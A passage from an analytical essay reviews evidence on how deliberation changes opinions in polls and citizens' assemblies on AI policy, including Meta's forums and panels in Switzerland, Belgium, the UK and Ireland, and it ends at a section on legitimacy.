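These causes are hard to separate in the polls on AI. Participants in Meta's forums filled in the first questionnaire before they saw any briefing materials and the second after the last expert panel. The control group received no materials. Subtracting the control group's change therefore removes the effect of answering twice but leaves the other five causes mixed together.

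### Answering the same questions twice

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared participants with controls in two of Meta's polls: the 2022 forum on the metaverse, which had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the 2023 forum on chatbots. It examined how people's answers changed and how far apart those answers were.

The controls' answers moved closer together even though they had discussed nothing. Their variance, a standard measure of disagreement, fell on 97 per cent of the questions in 2022 and 98 per cent in 2023, typically by 6 or 7 per cent. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to panel conditioning, the effect of having taken the same survey before. Someone who has had to rate a proposal may go on thinking about it afterwards. Random error doesn't explain the fall in variance, because if answers were equally error-prone in both surveys, they should be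 equally spread out in both.

The participants' results were more varied. In 2022 their disagreement fell on 61 per cent of questions and rose on the rest. In 2023 it fell on 91 per cent, with a median fall of 9.3 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for the controls. The discussions therefore can't be credited with all the convergence on chatbots, because a good deal of it also happened without them.

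Goyal and colleagues were mainly interested in whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. Suppose three participants rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If their final ratings are 4, 5 and 6, they have moved closer together but kept their order. If the final ratings are 5, 4 and 6, the spread is the same, but the first two participants have changed places. A statistic called Kendall's τ (tau) measures this by comparing every pair of participants:

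τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

In the first case τ is 1. In the second, two pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ is 1/3. In the 2023 forum the median τ was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, and in 2022 it was 0.248 and 0.296. Participants had the lower τ on 93 per cent of the questions in 2023 and 97 per cent in 2022. The researchers take this as a sign that people reconsidered their positions and didn't just drift together towards the average.

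The difference is very consistent but small. A τ of 0.385 means that about 31 per cent of pairs reversed their order, and a τ of 0.327 means about 34 per cent did. So in 2023 deliberation was associated with about three more reversals per hundred pairs than the 31 among people who had only answered the questions twice.

Participants' rank order can also change without anyone reconsidering the merits. If everyone at one table follows a confident supporter and everyone at the next follows a confident opponent, many of them will change places in the ranking with people at the other table. Conformity then lowers τ, although the researchers associate conformity with a stable order.

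### Briefing materials and private reflection

The best-known evidence that people change their minds before discussion starts comes from a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin*, found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. They argue that internal reflection, or "deliberation within", might matter far more than theorists of deliberation have assumed.

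One jury can't show how common this is, and the order of the phases makes the result hard to interpret. The jurors received the information first, so discussion could only change the views that the information hadn't already changed. If they had talked first, discussion might have had the larger effect. The information phase also isn't purely private, since members of a minipublic usually hear witnesses together and can see how the others react.

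*Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a post on a blog about selecting citizens by lot, draws on the Australian jury to recommend exposing people to balanced evidence without encouraging them to talk. The post's reason is that discussion undermines the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. Yet it also cites research in which people who discussed the evidence changed their opinions more than people who only received it. If both findings are right, discussion has an effect beyond that of the evidence, but whether this comes from good argument or pressure is an open question.

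One criticism of deliberative democracy is that talking with others changes minds less than solitary reflection does. Landemore and Mercier, in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, place this claim at one extreme of the criticisms. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that solitary reflection is better, because someone who thinks alone may mostly find more reasons for what she already believes, with nobody there to object.

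In an online deliberative poll analyzed in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015), participants who gained more knowledge generally didn't change their opinions more. In one of the paper's models, they changed less. This suggests that briefing materials don't work mainly by informing people, because if they did, those who learned most should have changed most. The poll was held in January 2004, before the American presidential primaries. The analysis covers 264 people in 15 groups who met for five one-hour voice chats on the Iraq war, trade and the economy.

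Westwood found no relationship between opinion change and either general knowledge or knowledge of the specific issue, but this is weaker evidence against learning than it seems. Of the 31 questions in the general knowledge test, 24 asked where presidential candidates stood on policies, and a person can learn a candidate's view on trade without gaining any reason to change her own. Westwood also points out that the issues discussed were prominent and partisan, and that many people already held strong views on them. Most deliberative polls deal with more obscure subjects, where participants may form opinions as they learn. Rules for chatbots in 2023 were closer to those subjects than the Iraq war was in 2004.

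### Arguments heard in discussion

Westwood also recorded who spoke to whom. Of 2,332 relevant statements, 821 replied to or otherwise addressed a particular person. Some justification was offered in 89 per cent of these, compared with 69 per cent of statements to the whole group. He then counted the justified statements each participant received from people to their left and to their right.

On all four issues Westwood tested, each such statement from a more liberal member was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Statements from more conservative members were associated with shifts of 0.06 to 0.10 points in the conservative direction on three of the four issues. Westwood concludes that individual persuasion drives most opinion change.

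Part of this pattern could arise without persuasion. A participant who starts very conservative has more people to her left, so more of the remarks aimed at her will come from that side. Regression to the mean would also make her second answer less extreme. Westwood adjusts for party and for how far each person started from the group's median, but not for which side of it they started on.

Other small studies connect opinion change with what people said. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Gerber and colleagues of 13 small-group discussions in EuroPolis, a deliberative poll of citizens from across the European Union. It found that statements backed by reasons led to more opinion change. Goyal and colleagues also cite a study of 65 people in eight groups, in which sharing personal experiences had a significant effect.

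Goyal and colleagues examined the question on a larger scale, using transcripts from Shaping Our Future, a deliberative poll held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. Its 617 participants discussed eight proposals, such as electing the president by national popular vote and giving every adult 1,000 dollars a month. They met in 116 groups, first 60 on political reform and then 56 on climate and the economy.

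The researchers had language models rate 6,232 statements. GPT-4o rated each one as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). GPT-4 rated justification and novelty from 1 to 5. They averaged the ratings for each group's discussion of each proposal, which gave 460 observations. They then compared these averages with the change in the group's average opinion, measured from 0 to 10, and adjusted for the group's initial opinion, the number of statements and the proposal.

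Support voiced in the discussion was the strongest predictor of change. Suppose two groups discuss the same proposal with average justification, and the statements in one are half a point more supportive. The model predicts that its opinion will rise by 0.8 points more than the other group's:

0.5 × 1.60 = 0.80

If justification is one point above average in both groups, the predicted gap is larger:

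0.5 × (1.60 + 0.47) ≈ 1.04

The extra 0.47 is statistically significant (p = 0.021). Novelty made no detectable difference to the influence of supportive statements.

This fits the idea that people respond to reasons. If participants only counted how many others were in favour, a bare "I agree" should influence them as much as a supported argument. On average, 28 per cent of participants were silent on a proposal. They also tended to move in the direction of the discussion, by 1.19 points for each point of support, and they can't have talked themselves into a view by speaking. Organisers assigned people to groups at random, so there is no obvious reason why the silent members of a supportive group would have reacted especially well to the briefing.

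The same results could also reflect considerable social influence. At an average level of justification, voiced support already predicts a substantial shift, as it would if people were going along with the mood at their table. Silent members could be deferring to the other participants as easily as learning from them. The researchers caution that their analysis is observational and doesn't identify causes, and this poll had no control group.

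The measure of justification is also a poor measure of good reasons. GPT-4 rated whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". When a participant with a tremor described struggling with confirmation screens, she gave Ruth a relevant moral consideration, and her story would have scored well. But a vivid story about a freak accident could score just as well and mislead the whole table.

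The finding on novelty needs similar care. The 95 per cent confidence interval for novelty's effect runs from about −0.69 to 0.45, so the data only just exclude an effect as large as that of justification. Moral learning also doesn't require new information, and Ruth's involved none.

### Respect and following the group

Neblo tested whether opinions change in the ways theories of deliberation require. In 1995 he had 270 students from six universities in the American Midwest discuss affirmative action, whether gay people should serve in the military, and whether to replace progressive taxation with a flat tax. They met in 54 groups of five and answered questionnaires individually about five weeks before and five weeks after the discussion. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, they had no moderator, already knew one another and had to reach a group decision on each issue.

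Discussion clearly affected the groups' decisions, which differed from the median of members' earlier opinions in 78 per cent of groups on affirmative action, 50 per cent on the flat tax and 37 per cent on military service. Neblo wanted to know whether it affected them in the right way. He used theories of deliberation to predict that ideology and hostility towards other groups would influence opinions less after discussion, and that people would be swayed more by those whose opinions they respect than by their friends.

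The results for affirmative action come closest to evidence of moral improvement. The influence of ideology on participants' answers fell by about three-quarters. Dislike of Black people also lost influence, because the people who felt it moved towards those who didn't. Neblo argues that meeting halfway would not have been an improvement. His argument relies on a standard independent of the discussion, namely that racial hostility is a bad basis for an opinion on policy. The result is persuasive because most people accept that standard. It is harder to name an equally uncontroversial standard for AI romance.

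The findings were weaker for military service, where people with positive feelings about gay people and people with negative feelings both moderated their views. There was little sign of the predicted changes on the flat tax, where most groups lacked the information for a useful discussion.

Friendship, trust and frequent contact didn't predict whose views a participant moved towards, but respect did on affirmative action and military service. On military service, the later opinions of respected group members predicted a participant's later opinion better than her initial answer did, especially when the discussion was of high quality. Neblo infers that participants were partly taking cues from those they respected and partly listening to their arguments. But the participants at each university lived together and could keep talking for five more weeks before the final questionnaire, so their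 opinions may have moved together because of conversations he didn't record.

Neblo also found that participants' private answers moved towards the group's decision, even after he accounted for the opinions of the members they respected. The effect was significant for military service and the flat tax. He suggests that some people followed the decision because they thought the group had reached it fairly, and several gave this reason in the discussions. If he is right, this change was accommodation, even though it appeared in a private questionnaire five weeks later. Estlund would not ask outvoted members to change their answers for this reason.

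The same pattern could come from conformity, or from good arguments made by people the participant hadn't listed as respected. Deliberative polls avoid part of the problem because participants have no group decision to follow, but a private questionnaire at the end of a citizens' assembly may not show what members would have thought if the vote had gone the other way.

### The influence of advantaged members

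If men, graduates and richer people dominate discussions, a group's opinion should move towards the views those people held at the start. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for this shift in 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They counted each group's opinion on each issue as a separate case, which gave them 2,601 cases.

Groups moved towards the initial views of their advantaged members in 45 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on whether the researchers defined advantage by gender, education, income or all three together. In the rest, they mostly moved away from those views. The average movement never exceeded 1.5 per cent of the scale's length in either direction. Advantaged and disadvantaged members generally moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further.

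This is strong evidence that those groups do not routinely dominate deliberative polls. It is weaker evidence against domination by confident individuals, who may be of either sex and any income. Neblo used a personality questionnaire to measure how dominant participants were. Dominant people had little extra influence on their discussion groups over affirmative action or military service, but a great deal over the flat tax, where members of racial minorities had less influence than others. He suggests that people who merely sound well informed are hard to resist when participants lack the knowledge to challenge each other.

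In Neblo's study, half the groups reached a decision on the flat tax that differed from the one their initial opinions implied, even though these were the worst discussions in the study. A large change in a group's position therefore doesn't show that the discussion was good. This is a concern for minipublics on AI, since many participants in Meta's 2023 forum were still poorly informed at the end. Expert panels and the Stanford platform's 45-second limit on each turn when others are waiting offer some protection that Neblo's groups did not have.

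### Do groups go to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that deliberation tends to make like-minded groups more extreme, which he calls the law of group polarisation. Suppose eight of ten people at a table are mildly opposed to humanlike chatbots. The group will hear more arguments against such chatbots than for them, and the other two people may keep quiet or give way to fit in. By the end, the group may be strongly opposed without having heard a balanced discussion.

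Luskin and colleagues found that groups in deliberative polls did not tend to move towards the end of the scale they started nearer to. Groups did so in 45 per cent of cases, and the average movement was 2.2 per cent of the scale's length towards the middle. Individuals still changed their opinions, with the average participant moving by a fifth of the scale on each issue.

The researchers attribute the lack of polarisation to the design of the polls, including randomly mixed groups, balanced materials, moderators who discourage people from announcing which side they are on, and the absence of a joint decision. But they didn't vary these features experimentally, so they can't say which of them prevented polarisation.

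Neblo's results suggest that moderation and briefing materials may not be essential. His groups had neither and had to make a joint decision, yet their members' opinions became no more spread out on any issue and converged on military service. Each group included at least one liberal and one conservative by design, so disagreement within the group may matter more than a moderator. That would be consistent with Sunstein's claim, which concerns people who already agree. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers in which about as many reported more polarisation after deliberation as reported less.

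Social pressure might also make the members of a group more alike without making them more extreme. Luskin and colleagues found that opinions within groups converged in 59.5 per cent of cases, but only slightly. The standard deviation fell by an average of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a group of 20 with a typical spread of opinion, just two people moving a tenth of the scale towards the average would produce a slightly larger fall.

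Even this may overstate the effect of discussion, because the researchers compared the change with zero rather than with a control group. In their example of a group of 20, the standard deviation starts at 0.245, and a fall of 0.013 would reduce the variance by about 10 per cent. In Meta's polls, the variance fell by 6 or 7 per cent among the controls, who had no discussion. The polls differ too much for an exact comparison, but answering the same questions twice could account for much of the convergence.

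Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants were mostly weighing the merits, since social pressure should have produced stronger patterns than they found. The inference is reasonable but indirect. If some tables follow a confident person towards the extreme and others towards the middle, the movements will cancel out in the average. The conclusion is also about what they call full-consideration attitudes, the opinions people would hold with unlimited information and time to think. They define these by each person's own values and interests, so moving towards them needn't mean moving towards a correct moral view.

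Their theory also implies that good deliberation can sometimes push people towards the extremes. Inattention and ignorance keep many people near the middle of the scale, and learning about the subject may give them reason to move. In Meta's 2023 forum on AI, however, participants' answers converged slightly more than the controls' did, even though few people had settled views on AI at the time. Participants may have drawn similar lessons from the same briefing, or felt some pressure to agree with others at their table. The figures also leave out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either questionnaire, and deliberation may have been most likely to spread out these people's views.

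### How often firm opinions reverse

Sceptics doubt that many participants switch from one firm view to the opposite firm view during a minipublic. Neblo published tables that break down students' final answers by their first answers, so readers can check this claim. Students chose among four positions on both affirmative action and the flat tax, and among three on military service.

| Issue | Same answer | Moved one step | Moved further | Went from one end to the other |
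|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action | 51% | 39% | 10% | 0 of 125 |
| Military service | 69% | 26% | 5% | 14 of 169 |
| Flat tax | 78% | 18% | 4% | 0 of 105 |

The last column counts only students' answers that started at one end of the range. Of these 399 answers across the three issues, 14 ended up at the opposite end. In Westwood's data, on each of nine questions, 42 to 59 per cent of participants gave the same answer before and after, and those who changed their answer were about as likely to become more extreme as less extreme.

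Complete reversals seem to be rare, as the sceptics say, but smaller changes can still matter. Of the 113 students who at first called affirmative action illegitimate in all its forms, 61 gave up that position, and 24 of them came to accept race as one consideration in hiring. The recordings suggest this was because many had objected to quotas, and had little left to say once others pointed out that the middle options didn't involve any. These students had learned that the options were different from what they had assumed, and may not have changed their moral views.

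Of the 55 students who wanted to exclude gay people from military service, 12 ended up favouring their service on the same terms as anyone else. The most effective argument compared the ban with racial segregation in the army, which President Truman had ended. Black students in particular became less opposed when they heard it. This is a good candidate for moral learning, because accepting the comparison meant applying a principle they already held to a case they had treated differently. Students who didn't deliberate gave much more stable answers, so random fluctuation probably doesn't explain most of the change, although Neblo couldn't randomly assign people to that comparison group.

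Neither Neblo nor Westwood established how firmly people held their opinions beforehand, so a sceptic can say that any opinion that changed was never firm. On AI, that may often be true. In Meta's 2023 forum, the median τ between the controls' first and second answers to the same questions was below 0.4, so many of their first answers can't have been settled convictions. Deliberation on such questions is more likely to help people work out what they think than to move them from one considered view to another. An analyst could tell which had happened only by asking participants, before they read the briefing, how sure they were.

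## How citizens' assemblies on AI reach joint recommendations

A citizens' assembly on AI mainly publishes a text that its members drafted and approved together, whereas a deliberative poll collects participants' private answers. To infer the members' opinions from the text, readers need to know how the members wrote it and voted on it.

### From 7,000 letters to 20 proposals

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the final report on the assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, describes the process day by day. The organisers sent 7,000 random addresses a questionnaire about AI and an invitation to the assembly. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and able to attend all four days. The organisers chose 40 of them by a weighted lottery and drew replacements for anyone who declined. Graduates made up 44 per cent of respondents, 49 per cent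 of the volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the final group, so the lottery more than offset the volunteers' surplus of graduates.

The assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. On the first day, members agreed on rules for their discussions, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the EPFL AI Center, and talked with two members of parliament. On the second day, they heard from more experts, then worked in groups to identify the main issues AI raises. They presented these to the whole assembly and held a preference vote. By the end of the weekend, they had eight clusters of issues.

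On the third day, members had to reduce the eight clusters to five. Groups could propose merging clusters if they explained the connection. The assembly merged some clusters and dropped one as a separate theme, though members could still use parts of it elsewhere. Members then split into five groups, and each group wrote one or two objectives for a single issue.

On the last day, members drafted proposals, some addressed to society and some to policymakers. The whole assembly debated the proposals and voted when it had to choose between them. Members followed the changes in wording on a large screen. The report's English translation calls these votes "trade-offs", which could suggest that members exchanged support. The EPFL AI Center's French version has "arbitrages par vote", which means only that members settled choices by voting. The members formally approved only the French wording of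 their proposals.

The assembly proposed a federal office for AI, long-term research funding, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and a task force on cybercrime. The report gives a total of 20 proposals but lists 19, because the fifth issue has only one proposal addressed to society.

The report includes no vote counts, rejected proposals or minority views, so readers can't tell whether the tax passed by 40 votes to none or by 21 to 19. In an exit survey, 39 members rated their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11 on average, and nobody gave a negative rating. This makes a bitter split unlikely, but a member could be satisfied with the report even if she voted against one of its proposals.

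The organiser also had an interest in research funding, one of the subjects. Salathé spoke on both days of the first weekend, and the proposal on research funding lists EPFL first among the institutions that might receive it. Members may well have wanted this anyway, since 57 per cent of the survey's respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they didn't feel pushed, but people don't always notice which options a speaker has left out.

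### Comparing the proposals with the survey

Some of the assembly's proposals closely match the survey results. Seventy per cent of respondents wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly, and the assembly asked for legislation and an independent body to audit compliance. Eighty-one per cent were worried about malicious uses such as hacking, and the assembly proposed the task force on cybercrime. Many members may have held these views before they arrived.

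None of the assembly's proposals requires AI systems to tell users they are dealing with a machine, although this was the survey's strongest consensus, with 90 per cent support. The assembly instead wanted a label to certify human work, which would require people to prove their work is human rather than require AI systems to identify themselves. The members may have taken disclosure by AI systems for granted, included it in their idea of ethical compliance, or lost it when they merged issues.

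Work became more prominent in the assembly than it had been among respondents' priorities for Swiss policy on AI. Respondents could choose up to two priorities. About 17 per cent chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers (9.1 per cent of all choices), while 68 per cent chose protecting personal data. The assembly made work one of its five issues and wrote four proposals on it, while data protection shared an issue with the reliability of online tools and cybercrime.

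About 40 per cent of respondents chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI as a priority. The preamble to the assembly's report calls for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own, but none of the numbered proposals would impose them.

These differences don't show that anyone changed their mind. Survey respondents could choose only two priorities, whereas the assembly could choose five issues, so an issue that few people ranked in their top two could still be included. Job losses worried 59 per cent of respondents, though few made them a priority. The 40 members were also a small, partly self-selected group. To learn how deliberation affected support for the tax on AI providers, the organisers would have needed to ask members about it before the first weekend.

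### How other panels approved their texts

Panels in other countries used different rules. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) reports on a panel that met from February to April 2024. The People's Panel on AI met alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its members heard from experts, tried AI tools and watched the summit's livestream, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) covers the Irish jury organised by IPPOSI, a platform for patient organisations, science and industry.

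| Place | Members | Length | How members settled the text | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | Four days | Votes between proposals in plenary | Federal AI office, tax on job losses, label for human work |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | Three weekends | A vote on each of nine messages | Treat deepfakes as high-risk, seek global agreements, keep humans involved in decisions |
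| United Kingdom, 2023 | 11 | Four days | Joint deliberation each day | A global governing body for AI |
| Ireland, 2024 | 24 | Twelve weeks, mostly online | At least 80 per cent had to find each recommendation acceptable | Statutory regulator, independent commissioner, national strategy |

The Irish rule comes closest to a direct test of what people can live with. Jurors rated each recommendation on a five-point scale: love it, like it, live with it, lament it or loathe it. A recommendation passed if at least 80 per cent chose one of the top three ratings. With all 24 jurors voting, five could block a recommendation by choosing either of the bottom two ratings, even if the other 19 loved it. Because the top three ratings counted equally, a recommendation could pass if 20 jurors could merely live with it and four loathed it.

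This procedure suits a negotiated settlement because it favours texts that few people find unacceptable. The jurors' 25 recommendations may not have been compromises, though, since all 24 jurors might have strongly supported every one. The fact that a recommendation passed doesn't show whether jurors believed in it or only tolerated it, but the spread of ratings would help to show this. The jury also produced a minority report, according to *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), an article by iheed, a company that employs one of the jurors.

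The Belgian organisers asked members whether they agreed "to put this message in the report" for the authorities. A member could say yes because she agreed with the message or because she thought it fairly described the group's discussion. This ambiguity matters because all nine messages passed almost unanimously. One man abstained on the message about human involvement even though he agreed with it, because he felt too limited in his ability to join the debate. It would be wrong to count his abstention as disagreement with the message.

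The Belgian report explains the other objections. One member thought that making polluters pay for AI's environmental costs would be hard to implement and would mainly punish research. Another asked why AI should be punished for its consumption when other communication programmes were not. Two members doubted that the panel knew enough to include any message on the economy. The report has a disclaimer saying that the panel had not reached a fully developed vision on this subject, and it proposes a separate citizens' panel. These explanations are more useful than a count alone because they distinguish people who rejected a proposal from people who thought it premature.

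### Where bargaining can enter

When an assembly has more ideas than places on its final list, merging ideas lets members keep part of what they want. The Swiss report doesn't list which clusters the groups merged, but the final wording of the second issue covers wider and more equal access to AI, healthy and ethical use, limiting dependency and encouraging people to meet in the real world. Someone who wants more people to use AI and someone who wants them to use it less could both support this issue. Members with these views might have discovered a shared concern for people's wellbeing, or they might have put two conflicting aims side by side because neither side wanted its aim left out of the final five.

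Softer wording can serve the same purpose. The Belgian panel placed many of its concrete ideas under the heading "Avenues to explore". One was a universal basic income, which the panel called a valid avenue in an economy where AI plays a major role. Supporters could welcome the mention, and sceptics could accept it because exploring an idea doesn't commit anyone to adopting it.

Members can also soften a text because they are unsure. On the economy, the Belgians said they had more questions than answers. The organisers had encouraged tentative wording by suggesting that members discuss how AI might develop rather than tell the EU what to do. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the organising firm Missions Publiques, calls the result a vision of what is and isn't desirable rather than a list of recommendations. On the last weekend, experts criticised the drafts before members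 finalised them. If members weakened a claim because an expert had pointed out a factual mistake, the change would reflect learning rather than bargaining.

Vague wording makes it hard to interpret agreement between assemblies. The Belgian panel wanted AI to help people without replacing them. The Irish jurors thought AI in health care "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them" (*Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, The Irish Times). The British members' first recommendation was a global governing body for AI (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*), and the Belgians also wanted global agreements. Tim Davies, whose organisation ran the British panel, writes in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024) that many of the Belgian messages resonate with the British panel's findings.

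Separate groups that reach the same conclusion may all have recognised good reasons for it, but they may also have heard similar experts and read similar news. People can also agree on a principle like "help people without replacing them" while disagreeing about what it allows. One person might let AI read every X-ray under a doctor's supervision, while another might let it do only the doctor's paperwork.

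Members can also trade support across proposals. Suppose 14 of 40 members want a tax on AI providers, another 14 want more money for sports clubs, and everyone else opposes each idea. Each proposal would lose 26 to 14. If each group cares more about passing its own proposal than about stopping the other, they can agree to vote for both. Both proposals then pass 28 to 12, although nobody has changed their mind about taxes or sports clubs. The bargain gives 28 people what matters most to them, but the other 12 lose both votes, so the large majorities don't show that the terms were fair to everyone.

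The Swiss assembly proposed both a tax on AI providers and more funding for sports clubs, but nothing in its report indicates that members traded votes on them. Members had little reason to trade by the last day, because each issue had its own places and a proposal about work didn't have to compete with one about sports clubs. They had more reason a day earlier, when eight clusters were competing for five places.

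The 40 members were split into five groups, so about eight people worked on each issue. On the last day, members might have tacitly traded support, leaving other groups' drafts alone in the hope that others would do the same for them. They might also have trusted the people who had spent longest on a subject. In either case, proposals would have passed easily in plenary, with support from some members who had hardly considered them.

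A vote on a package has the same effect as a trade, even if nobody arranges one. Each Belgian message was several paragraphs long and combined observations, principles and suggestions for action. The man who objected to making polluters pay could vote against that idea only by opposing the whole message, which also asked the public debate to take account of AI's ecological footprint. Other members may have disliked one suggestion and approved the whole message anyway. The Irish jurors avoided much of this problem by voting on each recommendation, and then held a final session to endorse the whole report.

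### Permission with conditions

Assemblies often approve a use of AI with conditions. In Ireland, the jury supported automatically including people's health data in AI training, provided that people are clearly informed and can opt out, according to IrishHealthPro's *Calls for a regulator to oversee AI use in healthcare* (2025).

The jurors may have reached this rule by working out a principle that patients owe something to future patients, who will benefit from better tools, but should keep control over their own records. Automatic enrolment follows from the duty to future patients, and the right to leave follows from patients' control over their records. A juror who accepted this principle would choose the rule even if she could decide alone.

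The opt-out may also have been a compromise between jurors who wanted hospitals to ask for consent first and jurors who wanted to use everyone's data so that the tools would work well for all patients. It lets patients refuse while still giving the tools most of the data. Jurors on both sides could accept it and still think the other side was wrong.

The recommendation reads the same whether jurors agreed on the reason for it or compromised, but, as with the spending limit for AI agents, the difference would matter when someone had to apply it. Suppose a hospital informs patients only with a poster in a waiting room, which many patients will never see. Jurors who agreed that patients should keep control would share a reason to call the poster inadequate, while jurors who had compromised might not.

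Conditional wording in a recommendation is, on its own, weak evidence of bargaining. In Meta's 2023 deliberative poll, most participants privately supported letting chatbots use past conversations if users are informed and can delete them. Participants had no joint text to negotiate, so people can evidently favour a conditional rule without conceding anything. But Stanford and Meta wrote the conditions in that poll, whereas assembly members may add conditions to win over particular opponents.

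Organisers can also word the question in a way that encourages conditional answers. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* describes a jury of 30 people who deliberated for 18 days in 2023, mostly online. The organisers asked them under which circumstances, "if any", health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. A juror would answer with a condition, such as supervision by a doctor, whether they had believed in it from the start or had negotiated it.

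Sometimes an assembly gives a reason that makes one explanation more likely. The Belgian assembly mostly agreed that those who pollute by using AI should pay for it, but decided that an AI system's value to society mattered even more. For example, it found the environmental impact of health care AI acceptable because such AI can save lives. This looks like a refined principle, since it explains the exception and readers can apply it to other cases, such as AI that helps reduce a factory's waste. Some members may still have supported it only as a compromise.

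The Belgian passage on war is harder to classify. The panel could "accept the idea of a decision by a machine" if humans take part in the input phase and control the data the machine uses, because both humans and machines make mistakes. That is a reason for each to check the other, but it doesn't explain why a human should be involved before the machine decides rather than when it fires. The condition may be a compromise between members who wanted a human to approve every strike and members who valued the machine's accuracy, or it may be the result of hurried drafting.

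The Swiss and Belgian assemblies also proposed different defaults for AI's use of authors' work. The Swiss wanted authors to be able to refuse, which suggests that use is allowed until an author objects. The Belgians suggested exploring a licensing system in which users would need permission first. Both approaches protect authors' control over their work, but an author who does nothing gives AI companies access only under the Swiss one. If the members were only working out what respect for authors requires, at least one assembly did not reach a full answer. If they were negotiating, we would expect them to bargain hardest over the default, because many people never change it.

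### What the organisers measured

The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and end of the panel. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and agreement that AI development is worrying fell from 3.5 to 2.8. These are large changes, but the report gives only averages and mentions no control group. Three of the 60 members dropped out, which could have affected the averages slightly. The questions covered general attitudes and political trust, but not making polluters pay, the risk category for deepfakes or any other specific proposal in the nine messages.

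Average agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, so by the end most members must have rejected the idea. Yet the first message in the panel's joint text warns of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. Members may have thought the risks were real but that governments could manage them with training and planning. Or a few members may have been worried, and the rest may have seen no harm in including their concerns. Someone who read only the message would probably have guessed that the panel had become more worried about jobs.

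In Switzerland, members reported a more favourable perception of AI on average after the four days, a statistically significant shift. This doesn't measure whether they changed their minds about proposals such as a federal office or a tax. Members had answered a questionnaire at recruitment, but it couldn't ask about proposals that nobody had written yet. Organisers of other assemblies could measure such changes by asking members in advance about likely options, such as a new regulator, and then asking each member privately about the same options at the end.

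Nenad Stojanović, a political scientist who co-founded Demoscan, the association that designed the Swiss process, claims that a citizens' assembly turns "intuitive opinion into reflective judgment". In the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, he cites as support the time members have, the information they receive, the neutral setting and the reasoned proposals they produce. These are good conditions for reflection, but without a record of each member's opinion on the proposals before and after the assembly, nobody can tell how many of the 40 changed their minds about them, or in which direction. The same text could have come from members who had wanted a federal AI office for years, members who came to want one on the third day, and members who never wanted one but let it through.

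The joint texts are evidence of what a group was prepared to publish together. The Irish jury's voting rule also shows that at least four-fifths of those voting found each recommendation tolerable. That is useful to a government looking for a policy that won't provoke much resistance, but it doesn't show whether the jurors thought the policy was right.

### National assemblies that have yet to meet

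Salathé would like to extend the Swiss process to all the country's language regions. In the United Kingdom, the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents a report recommending a permanent, properly resourced citizens' assembly on AI and society with a continuing role in government decisions.

Ireland has come closer to convening a national assembly. A parliamentary committee on AI proposed one in its first interim report, among 85 recommendations (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*). It repeated the proposal in its second interim report on 9 June 2026, when the government had not yet set one up. In a statement that day, the committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, called on the government to do so and praised earlier Irish assemblies for shaping consensus on major national issues (Fine Gael, *Government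 should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

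## Whether the result is legitimate for people who did not take part

Ruth spent a weekend discussing whether an AI agent should ask before it spends its user's money. Her neighbour Tom did not take part, but if the company adopts the participants' spending limit, his agent will follow it too. If the participants' later answers show better moral judgment, Tom has some reason to think the limit is right, even if he doesn't know why. If they only reached a settlement, he has less reason to accept the limit, because a bargain doesn't normally bind people who weren't party to it.

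### The right to decide and the appearance of it

A decision has normative legitimacy if whoever made it had the right to make it, or if it deserves acceptance. It has perceived legitimacy if people regard it as rightful. Tom might accept the limit because the company advertises it as the public's choice, although the company wrote every option and dropped the results it disliked. He might also resent a rule from a fair assembly because he had never heard of the assembly.

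Convenors tend to promise that people will see the result as legitimate. The Behavioural Insights Team, Meta's partner in its forums, predicted that deliberation among users would lead to policies "more likely to be widely recognized as legitimate". That may be true, and it would be useful, since people follow rules more readily when they think the rules are fair. But the philosopher Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, maintains that only arguments can settle whether people ought to defer to a minipublic, not their perceptions or those of political philosophers.

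How much justification a company owes Tom depends on its power over him. A bakery needs no mandate to choose which bread it sells. If Tom can change the spending limit in his settings or switch to another agent, the company's choice is much like the bakery's. He has a stronger complaint if his employer makes him use the agent, or if every large company adopts the same limit. The second possibility is plausible. Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab that runs the Industry-Wide Forum, lists the long-term development of industry standards among the forum's aims in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025).

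### Fair terms for people who were absent

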